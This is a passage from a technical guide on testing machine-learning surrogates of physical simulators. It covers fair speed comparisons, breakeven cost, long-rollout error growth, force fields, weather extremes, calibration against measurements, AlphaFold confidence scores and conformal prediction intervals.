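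The test data can also contain the simulator's errors. Every numerical method introduces characteristic errors, such as a slight blurring of sharp fronts. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually take training and test data from the same solver, so a surrogate that copies the solver's errors can score at least as well as one that has learned the physics. A team can detect this by recomputing some test cases on a much finer grid or with a different numerical method.

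### Speed at equal accuracy: the fluid solvers

Researchers usually build surrogates for speed, but many published claims of speed rest on unfair comparisons with the conventional solver. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) proposed two rules for a fair comparison in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. The methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional method must be efficient for the problem.

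The first rule matters because any conventional solver runs faster on a coarser grid. A surrogate that takes one second with a 5% error appears to be 3,600 times faster than a simulation that takes an hour with a 0.01% error, but a coarser simulation with a 5% error might also take one second.

McGreivy and Hakim found 76 papers reporting that a learned model beat a conventional solver on equations related to fluid flow. Sixty of them (79%) broke at least one rule. The two researchers then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional solvers, which beat the learned model in seven. The table shows four of the ten.

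| Equation | Published claim for the learned model | Result with a stronger conventional solver |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow (Navier–Stokes) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional fluid flow (Navier–Stokes) | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| One-dimensional advection, in which a flow carries a substance along | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation, often used to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

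McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave negative results unpublished. In a sample of 232 abstracts that reported experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones. They acknowledge that this evidence is suggestive, not conclusive. Their search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather models, so the 79% figure doesn't describe surrogates in general or those published since.

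Later work has largely accepted the criticism. Brandstetter's response in the same journal, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), still calls learned solvers promising but agrees that the field needs stronger benchmark problems. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) repeats the finding as a lesson for turbulence research. It adds that a network built for one equation and one geometry has an unfair advantage over a software library designed to handle many equations and geometries.

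Another easily forgotten baseline is a conventional solver fitted to the same data as the network. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) used linear regression to estimate the unknown coefficients of an equation, then solved the equation numerically. The fitted solver generalized better than a neural operator trained on the same data.

*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) turns this advice into an audit procedure that requires at least one strong conventional solver for each family of equations and a full account of the computing resources used. The paper's audit of one neural method had to use published scores for the competing networks because their developers had not released the code.

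Even a fair comparison of running times omits the cost of building the surrogate. McGreivy and Hakim suggested calculating how many times a team must use a surrogate before it pays for itself, and Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, turned this into a practical measure:

N = B / (C − c)

where B is the cost of generating the training data and training the model, C is the cost of one conventional simulation of equal accuracy, and c is the cost of one surrogate prediction. If c is as large as C or larger, the surrogate never pays for itself.

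Suppose a surrogate takes 100,000 seconds of computing to build and 0.1 seconds to run. Compared with a simulation that takes 10 seconds, it saves computing time overall after about 10,100 runs. If a coarser simulation reaches the surrogate's accuracy in 1 second, the surrogate needs about 111,000 runs to save time. A team that needs 20,000 runs would wrongly choose to build the surrogate if it compared it only with the slower simulation.

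Zhang and colleagues tested eight learned models. On simple benchmark problems, the models typically needed tens or hundreds of thousands of runs to break even. A full simulation of one of these problems took only about 0.04 seconds, so a surrogate could save little time. For flows past several obstacles, which are much slower to simulate, a few thousand runs were usually enough. The researchers conclude that surrogates become more worthwhile as problems get harder, even though their errors also grow. These results are more favorable to surrogates than McGreivy and Hakim's, but the study didn't count the computation needed to train the pretrained models beforehand and included no out-of-distribution tests.

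Huang and Stuart compared only the computation needed for each new prediction, excluding training, and still found that neither the neural operator nor the conventional solver was better overall. The neural operator was faster on all three problems when modest accuracy was enough. For the porous rock and the two-dimensional flow, that meant errors of around 1% or more, and the neural operator was often about ten times faster. The conventional solver was better when the task required high accuracy.

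The researchers' hardest problem was predicting the air pressure on the surface of a car. A conventional simulation took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores to reach an average error of 12.1%, and the neural operator reached 12.0% with far less computing. The two errors are not strictly comparable, because the researchers measured each against a different set of reference simulations. A designer would also have to decide whether a 12% error is acceptable from either method.

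### Conservation laws and symmetries

A surrogate may break physical laws that conventional solvers often obey by design. In a closed basin, for example, the total mass of water must stay the same, so the team can add up the predicted mass after every step and compare it with the starting value. A gain of 0.01% per step is easy to overlook, but after 1,000 steps the basin would contain about 10.5% too much water.

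Symmetries provide a similar test. Rotating a molecule should rotate the forces on its atoms with it and leave its energy unchanged. The team can rotate a hundred test molecules at random and check whether the surrogate's predictions follow this rule. If the network's design already guarantees the symmetry, the test can reveal only coding errors.

When a surrogate predicts the complete solution, the team can also substitute its output into the original equations and calculate the residual, which is the amount by which the two sides differ. This check is not readily available for Huang and Stuart's car surrogate, because it predicts only the pressure on the car's surface and the equations also involve the air around the car.

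These tests take little computation because they need no reference simulation, so a team can apply them to every prediction, including those outside the training range. But passing them is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that predicts no change will conserve mass, energy and momentum perfectly. Jakeman and colleagues call for such physical checks mainly when scientists will use a model to explain how a system behaves. A model that only ranks designs might break a conservation law slightly and still be useful.

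### Why a small average error can mislead

Many surrogates predict a short step ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next step. Developers often report the error of a single step that starts from a correct state, but when a surrogate runs for many steps, only the first one does.

Suppose a surrogate adds an error of 0.1% at every step, always in the same direction. Friction or mixing in the system might shrink earlier errors by 5% per step, while an unstable flow might make them grow by 5%. If they grow, the total error after n steps is 0.1% × (1.05ⁿ − 1) / 0.05.

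| Steps | Earlier errors shrink by 5% per step | Earlier errors stay the same | Earlier errors grow by 5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 60 | 1.9% | 6.0% | 35% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 10% | 261% |

The one-step error is the same in all three columns, but after 100 steps the surrogate is either quite accurate or useless. A team therefore has to test the surrogate over as many steps as they plan to simulate with it.

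Huang and Stuart found this kind of growth in their two-dimensional flow. The error averaged around 1% over 30 steps, growing roughly linearly at first and faster later. They suggest that the surrogate's own errors may have moved its predicted states away from those in the training data. Training the model on two or three consecutive steps instead of one reduced the error but did not stop it from growing.

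Chaotic systems, such as the atmosphere, need a different comparison for long runs. Two runs of the same simulator with almost identical starting points will eventually disagree completely, so the team should not expect a surrogate to match either one point by point. The team can first measure how long two such runs stay close. After that, it should compare the surrogate's statistics with the simulator's, such as the average temperature, the size of typical fluctuations and the frequency of extremes.

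An average over test cases can also hide a few very bad predictions. If 95 cases have an error of 1% and five have an error of 40%, the average is just under 3%. Huang and Stuart's car surrogate had errors with a long upper tail, and the worst was for a relatively tall vehicle with strong pressure changes over the bonnet. Such errors are especially harmful when a program searches for the best design, because it can choose one that the surrogate wrongly predicts will perform well.

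Teams should therefore report a surrogate's worst errors as well as its average error. Zhang and colleagues calculated the break-even point twice, matching the conventional solver first to the surrogate's average error and then to its worst error. For two models they examined in detail, the break-even point was much higher on most problems when they used the worst error, so a team needing dependable accuracy would have to use the surrogate many more times before it saved computation overall.

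### Learned force fields

A learned force field predicts the forces on atoms, usually as a surrogate for DFT. A molecular dynamics program uses these forces to move every atom slightly, then recalculates the forces. Each step commonly covers a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond.

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (2026) shows why surrogates are both attractive to scientists and hard to test. For a cluster of 149 atoms, mostly cadmium and selenium, DFT took about 20 seconds per step and the learned force fields took 6 to 65 milliseconds. At a femtosecond per step, a one-nanosecond simulation would take more than seven months with DFT and about two to 18 hours with the learned force fields. In practice, nobody will have a DFT run that long to check the surrogate against.

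The researchers trained five force fields on the same 1,000 arrangements of the cluster and tested their predictions on another 2,000. They then simulated the cluster for a nanosecond with each one at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. A low error on the held-out arrangements did not guarantee a stable simulation. The researchers tried to repair the unstable models by adding training examples where the predictions were most uncertain. PaiNN and Allegro were still unstable after about 100 additions, and SchNet did not become stable within the limit the researchers had set.

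Software can detect the most obvious failures. *MLIPAudit* (2025) simulates a set of large biological molecules for 100,000 steps and checks for sudden temperature jumps and hydrogen atoms that drift away. Those steps cover only a tenth of a nanosecond, so a team planning a longer simulation needs a longer test.

A simulation can also be stable but wrong. *Dyna-Mat* (Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues, 2026) tests for such errors using 17 new simulations with forces calculated from quantum mechanics, on materials ranging from pure metals to molecular crystals. It repeats each simulation with 15 learned force fields and compares the results. One measure is the error in the radial distribution function, which describes how far apart the atoms tend to be. The error is scaled so that 0% is a perfect match and 100% is the error that a gas of randomly placed atoms would give.

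Models with lower force errors usually reproduced the structure better, so the force error is a reasonable way to choose which models to test further. But there were exceptions. For a platinum-cobalt alloy, UMA-M-P1, from the newest group of models, had a structural error of 21.5%, compared with 12.2% for the worst model in the oldest group.

Pressure was a more general problem. The typical force error fell by 62% between the oldest group of models and the third of the four groups, but the typical pressure error was 0.82 gigapascals (about 8,000 times atmospheric pressure) in both. The simulations hid the consequences by holding the size of the material fixed. In a simulation that let the material expand or contract, a pressure error this large could produce the wrong density. Gawkowski and colleagues think the pressure-related training data may be the cause.

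The two studies complement each other. The reference simulations in *Dyna-Mat* last at most 21 picoseconds, about 2% of a nanosecond, so they can show whether a model gives the right structure but not whether it stays stable for long. The nanosecond runs of the cadmium cluster test longer-term stability.

Performance also varies with the property being calculated. *ILMlip* (2026) tested a new family of general-purpose force fields on several properties. One version predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 kelvin, similar to other general-purpose models. The largest version did less well on amorphous materials, whose atoms have no regular pattern, ranking 11th of 21 models. A team studying glass should therefore test a force field on glass, regardless of its rank on a leaderboard for crystals.

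### Weather models and unseen extremes

Unlike the other surrogates in this section, AI weather models can be more accurate than the simulator they replace. Many learn from reanalysis rather than from the simulator's forecasts. Reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. Forecasters can also compare every prediction with the weather that follows. The main doubt is whether these models can predict an event stronger than any in their training data.

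The most direct way to test whether a surrogate model can extrapolate to stronger events is to remove the strongest events from its training data, retrain it and see whether it can predict them. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study that did this with tropical cyclones. The retrained model could not forecast Category 5 storms, the highest category, and the researchers concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker storms. To confirm that the missing storms caused the failure, a team should train a second copy of the model on the full data and give it the same test.

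The same paper applies this approach to StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. The researchers withheld extreme storms from training, then had the model generate 32 versions of each from its initial rainfall, without giving it the storm's duration or peak intensity. They also measured how closely the generated storms resembled the nearest storm in the training data, because a model can produce realistic extremes by copying storms it was trained on.

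A model with plenty of strong storms in its training data may do much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. Each model produces many possible forecasts, and the researchers scored the whole range against what happened. They compared the results with IFS-ENS, the physics-based ensemble forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The two AI models that the paper classes as operational improved on IFS-ENS, and by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe.

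This result is consistent with the experiment with missing storms, because forecasting a cyclone like those in the record is a different task from forecasting one stronger than any in the record. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* also cites earlier evaluations that found serious weaknesses in forecasts of record-breaking weather. A forecasting centre must do both tasks, so good average scores for cyclones are not enough to justify switching off the physical model.

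ECMWF has run its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system since February 2025. Running two systems in parallel is also a good way to test a new model before anyone relies on it. The centre can first produce forecasts for past dates, using only the information available at the time. Starting the model from reanalysis would give it an unfair advantage, because reanalysis includes observations that arrived after the forecast would have been issued. The centre can then run the new model live for several months and score both systems against the same observations.

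A live trial may still contain too few extremes. If a type of storm occurs twice a year on average and is equally likely in any season, a three-month trial has about a 61% chance of containing none. The centre therefore has to add past storms to the test. It also has to examine them separately, because a few dangerous errors would barely change a score averaged over the globe.

### When to return a case to the simulator

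No surrogate is reliable everywhere, so a team needs a rule for returning doubtful cases to the full simulator. Huang and Stuart call for such a rule but do not test one. A reasonable version sends a case back if any of the following is true:

- An input, or a combination of inputs, lies outside the tested range.
- The output breaks a conservation law or leaves a large residual.
- Several separately trained surrogates disagree by more than a fixed amount.
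- The prediction is so close to a decision limit that the surrogate's usual error could change the decision.

The last condition applies even when the surrogate is working normally. If a part fails at 500 degrees and the surrogate is usually accurate to within 20 degrees, a prediction of 490 should be checked with the simulator, but a prediction of 300 doesn't need to be.

The team should test this rule, like any other filter, on cases for which it has both the surrogate's prediction and the simulator's result. It must not use these cases to choose the rule's limits. Suppose 3% of 10,000 predictions have an unacceptable error, and the rule catches 90% of them but also sends back 10% of the good ones. The rule then sends back 1,240 predictions, of which 970 are good, and misses 30 bad ones.

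| | Bad predictions | Good predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the simulator | 270 | 970 | 1,240 |
| Accepted from the surrogate | 30 | 8,730 | 8,760 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The share of bad predictions among those accepted falls from 3% to about 0.3%, but the rule also reduces the time saved. If the simulator takes 100 seconds and the surrogate 0.1 seconds, the surrogate alone is 1,000 times faster. The combination is only eight times faster because the simulator still has to run 1,240 cases. The team should use the eightfold figure to calculate the break-even point.

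A rule for catching bad predictions may work on familiar cases but fail on unfamiliar ones, where surrogates trained on the same data may all agree on a wrong answer. The team can test for this by withholding a whole group, such as all tall vehicles, from both the training data and the data used to set the rule's limits. It then counts how many of the bad predictions for that group the rule catches.

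In a simulation with many steps, the rule also has to specify where the simulator takes over. The surrogate may have been wrong for several steps before a check fails, and a simulator that starts from the surrogate's latest state will carry the error forward. The program should save the state at regular intervals, so that it can restart the simulator from a state saved well before the failed check. The team can test this by comparing several restarted runs with full simulations.

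Once the surrogate is in use, the team should keep sending a random sample of accepted cases to the simulator, because bad predictions that the acceptance rule lets through would otherwise go unnoticed. If 300 such cases contain no bad predictions, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted predictions are bad. The team has to restart the count whenever someone retrains the surrogate or uses it on a different range of inputs.

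## Calibrating predictions against measurements

A surrogate can match its simulator closely and still be wrong about the world. In the invented glacier example, both gave about 300 metres a year, but satellites measured 360. A team needs measurements to find such a gap. It can use them to adjust the model until its output fits (parameter calibration) or to check whether the model is right as often as its stated confidence implies (probability calibration).

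### How fitting can hide a simulator's error

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed what has become the usual way to relate a simulator to reality:

measurement = simulator output + discrepancy + noise

The simulator's output depends on known conditions, such as ice thickness, and on parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as the friction beneath the ice. The noise is random measurement error, which *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) treats as normally distributed around zero. The discrepancy is the systematic gap that remains even when the modeller knows the true physical parameters, as *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) explains. According to *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015), Kennedy and O'Hagan argued that the discrepancy is not zero, because every simulator rests on simplifications. If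 a surrogate replaces the simulator, the surrogate's error adds a fourth term.

Suppose the glacier slides over the rock at 300 metres a year and internal creep adds 60 metres a year at the surface, so satellites measure 360. The simulator leaves out the creep. The sliding speed is inversely proportional to the friction, which is truly 1 on some scale, and with that value the simulator gives 300. The modeller doesn't know the true value, and lowers the simulator's friction to 0.83 to match the measured 360. The discrepancy seems to have gone, but the friction estimate is 17% too low.

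The error returns when conditions change. The table assumes that the creep stays at 60.

| | Real speed | Fitted simulator | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 360 | 360 | None |
| Friction halves | 660 | 720 | 9% too high |
| Friction doubles | 210 | 180 | 14% too low |

Adding a discrepancy term to the fit does not solve the problem by itself. A friction of 1 with a discrepancy of 60 fits today's measurement as well as a friction of 0.83 with no discrepancy, and so does every combination in between. Measuring the same speed again makes the value of 360 more certain but does not separate friction from discrepancy. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes parameters and discrepancy as fundamentally confounded, because the modeller's prior assumptions about the discrepancy can keep influencing the parameter estimates however much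 data the team collects. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) cites Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, who found that the only way to reduce the resulting bias was to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand.

A different kind of measurement can help. In the example, a borehole to the base of the ice would show that the ice slides at 300 metres a year, which would reveal the missing 60 metres a year. The remedies listed in the 2026 review include measuring several outputs and restricting the form the discrepancy can take.

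How much a wrong friction value matters depends on what the team wants to know. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, describe the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the physical response. The team may be able to ignore the error if it only wants the glacier's speed under conditions like today's, but not if it wants the friction itself or the loss of ice by 2100.

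Jakeman and colleagues recommend Bayesian calibration, which gives a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best fit. But if the model omits the discrepancy, more data will only narrow that range around 0.83. They also acknowledge that errors in a model's structure are hard to express as probabilities. The best protection is still to predict something that wasn't used in the fit, as in their check on the glacier's grounding line.

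### Reading a reliability diagram

Many models give a probability with each prediction, such as a 70% chance that a compound will bind to its target. One experiment cannot show whether 70% was the right figure. A team can check by grouping many predictions with similar probabilities and counting how many in each group came true. In this invented example, a laboratory has tested 1,000 compounds.

| Stated probability | Compounds | Compounds that bound | Observed frequency |
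|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 30% | 250 | 60 | 24% |
| 50% | 150 | 54 | 36% |
| 70% | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. If the model is perfectly calibrated, all points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the stated probabilities are too high, and points above it mean they are too low. In this example, the first point is on the diagonal and the others fall further and further below it, so the model is most overconfident about the compounds the team most wants to test.

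An observed frequency is less certain when it comes from fewer cases. The last group has only 20 compounds, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81% for its true frequency. That excludes 90%, so the overconfidence is probably real. If the group had only five compounds and three had bound, the observed frequency would still be 60%, but the interval would run from about 15% to 95%, and the team could not conclude that the model was overconfident.

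The team can correct the probabilities by replacing 90% with 60%, 70% with 50%, and so on, and should then test the corrected model on new data. This correction improves the forecasts but not the shortlist, because the compounds stay in the same order. Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every compound a 21.6% chance, the overall frequency in the table, would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the team choose between compounds.

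### AlphaFold's confidence scores and experimental maps

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score, called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. The score estimates how accurately the model has reproduced the distances between nearby atoms, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. Users have to learn from experiments what a given score means in ångströms.

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with X-ray data for 102 proteins. The researchers computed electron density maps without using the published structures, so the maps were not biased towards those structures. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published structures. The researchers also measured how far one predicted backbone atom in each amino acid was from its published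 position.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Errors above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal forms of the same protein, for comparison | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The scores clearly separate good regions from bad ones, but one in ten of the most confident positions was still off by more than 2 Å. These errors don't show that the score is miscalibrated, because it estimates local accuracy, and a section of a protein can have the right shape but be in the wrong place relative to the rest. Google DeepMind's own tests had found the score an unbiased estimate of local accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76. Errors in the distance between atoms were typically 0.1 Å for atoms 4 to 8 Å apart and 0.7 Å for atoms about 50 Å apart.

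Errors in the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that branch off the backbone, matter more to someone designing a drug. In regions with a confidence of at least 70, 20% of the predicted side chains differed substantially from the published structure, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the experimental map. Between two crystal forms of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. The predictions were no better at the sites biologists cared about. Of the 733 amino acids named in the papers describing these proteins, the predictions for 53 (7%) were incompatible with the maps.

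Some caution is needed with the lower rows of the table because 86% of the amino acids in the study scored above 90, compared with 36% in AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins. The predictions also did not account for ligands or the protein's chemical surroundings.

Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating AlphaFold's predictions as very useful hypotheses, and the predictions work well as starting points for an experiment. The review *AlphaFold two years on* reports that the same group took 215 structures that crystallographers had solved with extra experimental measurements and found that an AlphaFold prediction could serve as the starting model for 208 of them. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* reports that feeding the experimental data back into the prediction reduced the median deviation from 1.0 to 0.7 Å for crystal structures,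 and from 2.5 to 1.6 Å for structures from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules.

These results apply to AlphaFold2 and may not hold for its successors. For example, Broster and colleagues found that the confidence score in co-folding models was barely better than chance at telling right poses from wrong ones for the same protein and ligand. A team that adopts a new predictor should make its own version of the table, using structures that were not available when the developers trained it.

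### Split conformal prediction

A surrogate usually predicts a number, such as a binding strength or a temperature, often with no measure of confidence. Split conformal prediction uses the surrogate's past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. Coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the true value. Suppose a team wants 90% coverage and has 99 measured cases that were not used in training.

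1. Use the trained model to predict all 99 cases.
2. Calculate the absolute error of each prediction and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the target coverage by the number of cases plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 0.9 × 100 = 90.
4. Take the 90th smallest error as the half-width of the interval.
5. Add it to and subtract it from each new prediction.

If the 90th smallest error is 12 and the model predicts 80 for a new case, the interval runs from 68 to 92.

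The method works because the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, provided the case is no different in kind from the other 99. Its error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the interval contains the true value. This holds even if the model is bad or its errors don't follow a bell curve, although a bad model's intervals will be wide.

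The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the team might have drawn. A set that happens to have small errors makes the intervals too narrow. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) shows that the true coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution. With 99 cases, the true coverage would usually lie between about 83% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, it would usually be within two percentage points of 90%. With fewer than nine cases, a team cannot get a finite 90% interval.

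*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports a test on physics surrogates with 200 calibration cases. The intervals covered 89.11% of the true values against a target of 90%, and the paper attributes the shortfall to the size of the calibration set. That is plausible, because with 200 cases the coverage for a single output is expected to vary by about two percentage points.

Each of those intervals covers a single point in a predicted field, so the chance that all of them are right is much lower than the chance that any one is. If a field had 100 points with independent errors, and each interval had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 were right would be about 0.003%. The real chance is higher because errors at neighbouring points usually occur together, but an engineer who needs the highest temperature anywhere in a part should still calibrate that maximum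 directly.

The basic method also gives every prediction the same half-width, even though some cases are harder to predict than others. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that a team can train a second model to predict the surrogate's error. The team then divides each actual error by the predicted one and sorts these ratios instead of the errors themselves. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.5, each half-width is 1.5 times the predicted error, so a case with a predicted error of 4 gets a half-width of 6, and one with a predicted error of 20 gets 30.

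Even then, the guarantee applies to average coverage across all cases. Suppose the intervals cover 98% of 900 ordinary compounds and only 18% of 100 unusual ones. The overall coverage is 90%, but the intervals would mislead a chemist working on the unusual compounds. The team should therefore calculate the coverage of each group it cares about.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

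Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to appear in any order. Random draws from one population satisfy this assumption, but it fails for a glacier in a warmer climate when the calibration data come from recent decades.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested how well 12 ways of producing 95% intervals hold up when test cases differ from the training data. They used seven engineering datasets. When the test cases resembled the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test cases on every dataset. The researchers then used test cases outside the training conditions, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data, whose strength had to be predicted. The average coverage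 of the 11 methods that always gave an interval fell to between 40% and 75%, and the researchers could not detect a consistent ranking of the methods.

Tuning did not help either. The researchers tuned every method on the original data, as a team would have to before using a method, but improvements there did not predict improvements outside the training conditions. Some methods based on Gaussian processes, which estimate their own uncertainty, did reach full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the predicted quantity.

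The twelfth method used weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose 10% of an air sensor's calibration days were cold, but 60% of the days in its winter deployment will be. Each cold calibration day gets a weight of 6 (60/10) and each mild one gets 0.44 (40/90). The team finds the half-width from the weighted errors. This restores the target coverage if the weights are right and the sensor's errors on a cold day are the same as during calibration.

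With these weights, 99 calibration days provide only about as much information as 26 equally weighted ones. If hardly any calibration cases resemble the new one, the interval becomes infinite, which amounts to giving no answer. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, the weighted method gave infinite intervals for 85% of the cases outside the training conditions. Coverage was close to 95% for the cases with finite intervals, except for concrete, where it was only 67%. An infinite interval is reasonable when the team has no relevant data, but somebody then has to run the simulator or take a measurement.

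Sometimes the mix of outcomes changes rather than the mix of inputs. For instance, a new compound library may contain more insoluble molecules than the old one. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) estimates the new mix and weights the calibration cases to match it. This weighting gave more dependable coverage than the unweighted method on a set of solubility data.

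Surrogates that predict how a system changes over time are harder to calibrate because the system naturally drifts away from the calibration data. In *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026) examine how much coverage can still be guaranteed. They measure the distance between two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The guaranteed coverage falls by roughly this distance.

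The paper derives a formula for how the distance depends on the number of grid points when a quantity drifts at a constant rate. The table applies this formula to a drift equal to one-tenth of the natural variation at each point.

| Grid points | Distance between calibration and new data | Guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | None |

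Each extra grid point adds a little evidence that the new field comes from a later time, so even a slight drift is obvious on a fine grid. The guaranteed coverage is a worst case, and the actual coverage may be higher. Stiller and colleagues advise calibrating on a coarser grid or only on the region of interest. For linear equations with normally distributed starting conditions, they can also calculate the exact weights, which restores the guarantee at every future step, though the intervals may be too wide to be useful. This method doesn't apply to most fluid flows and glaciers, because they obey nonlinear equations.

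### Why the highest prediction disappoints

Exchangeability can fail even when every candidate comes from the same population as the calibration data, because the team chooses the candidates with the best predictions rather than a random sample. A prediction can be high because the candidate is good or because the model overestimated it.

If the true values and prediction errors for 1,000 candidates are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest prediction averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. True values and errors vary equally, so each accounts for half of that prediction on average, and the candidate's true value averages only about 2.3.

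The model is unbiased over all 1,000 candidates, and a conformal interval of about ±1.6 would contain the true value for 90% of them. But for the top candidate, the interval would run from about 3.0 to 6.2 and contain the true value only about one time in five.

The size of the disappointment depends on the errors.

| Standard deviation of errors | Best prediction | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
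| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

A worse model promises more and delivers less, so the team cannot use the height of the best prediction to choose between models. If it knows the two standard deviations, it can correct for the effect by shrinking each prediction towards the average. The prediction's distance from the average is multiplied by

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

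which is one-half when the two variances are equal. This shrinks every prediction by the same proportion, so the best candidate remains the best, but the team has a realistic idea of what it will measure.

A larger search increases the gap. With a million candidates instead of 1,000, the highest prediction would average 6.9 and that candidate's true value 3.4. The larger search still finds a better candidate than the smaller one, because the errors in this example are equally likely everywhere. Real surrogates are often badly wrong in some regions, and a search for the highest prediction will tend to end up there.

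Suppose one design in 1,000 has a feature that makes the surrogate overrate it by 6. A test on 100 random designs has a 90% chance of including none of them, so the surrogate will probably pass. A search through a million designs will find about 1,000 of them. The design with the highest prediction will then have a predicted value of about 10.6 on average and a true value of about 2.3, compared with a true value of 3.4 if the surrogate did not have this flaw. Many optimisers repeatedly change a design in whichever direction raises the prediction, rather than sampling at random, and they do this whether the rise comes from a real improvement or a growing error.

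*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) found that a search guided by an imperfect model can also make the model's uncertainty ranges unreliable where the search concentrates. A team can reduce the problem by keeping the search close to the training data, and by testing some of the top designs in each round with the simulator or an experiment and retraining on the results.

### Intervals for chosen and designed candidates

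Jin and Candès demonstrate the selection effect on real drug data in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022). About 3% of the molecules in their dataset were active against HIV. A conformal method labeled each molecule either "active" or, when it could not tell, "active or inactive", with 90% coverage overall. About 80% of the molecules it labeled "active" were inactive. At 99% coverage, more than 35% still were. The overall guarantee held because most molecules were labeled "active or inactive", which cannot be wrong. The errors were therefore all among the few molecules labeled "active", which are the ones a chemist would choose.

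Their remedy directly controls the share of inactive molecules in the shortlist. In a simple version, the team gives each new molecule a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration molecules that were inactive and scored higher. It then picks the longest shortlist whose p-values are all at or below a cutoff that rises with the list's length. For 1,000 molecules and a 20% limit on the inactive share, the cutoff for a shortlist of 50 is 0.2 × 50/1,000, or 0.01. About ten inactive molecules would pass that cutoff by chance, which is 20% of the 50. On the HIV data, this method kept the inactive share almost exactly at the chosen limit.

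Sometimes the team needs an interval for each molecule it has picked. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) calculate each interval only from the calibration cases that the selection rule would also have picked if they had been in the new molecule's place. In tests on drug data, ordinary conformal intervals were sometimes too narrow for the selected molecules and sometimes too wide, while the new intervals had the stated coverage. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same approach. The approach needs a lot of data when the selection is strict. If a team picks the top 1%, only about one in 100 calibration cases will qualify, so it would need about 9,900 measurements to get 99 usable errors.

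Both methods assume that the team picks from an existing library that resembles its calibration data. A program that designs new molecules to raise the model's predictions produces a different distribution of molecules. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022), Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues correct for this difference by weighting each measured case by how likely the design program is to produce it, relative to the process that produced the training data. The weights must also account for the program's dependence on those same data.

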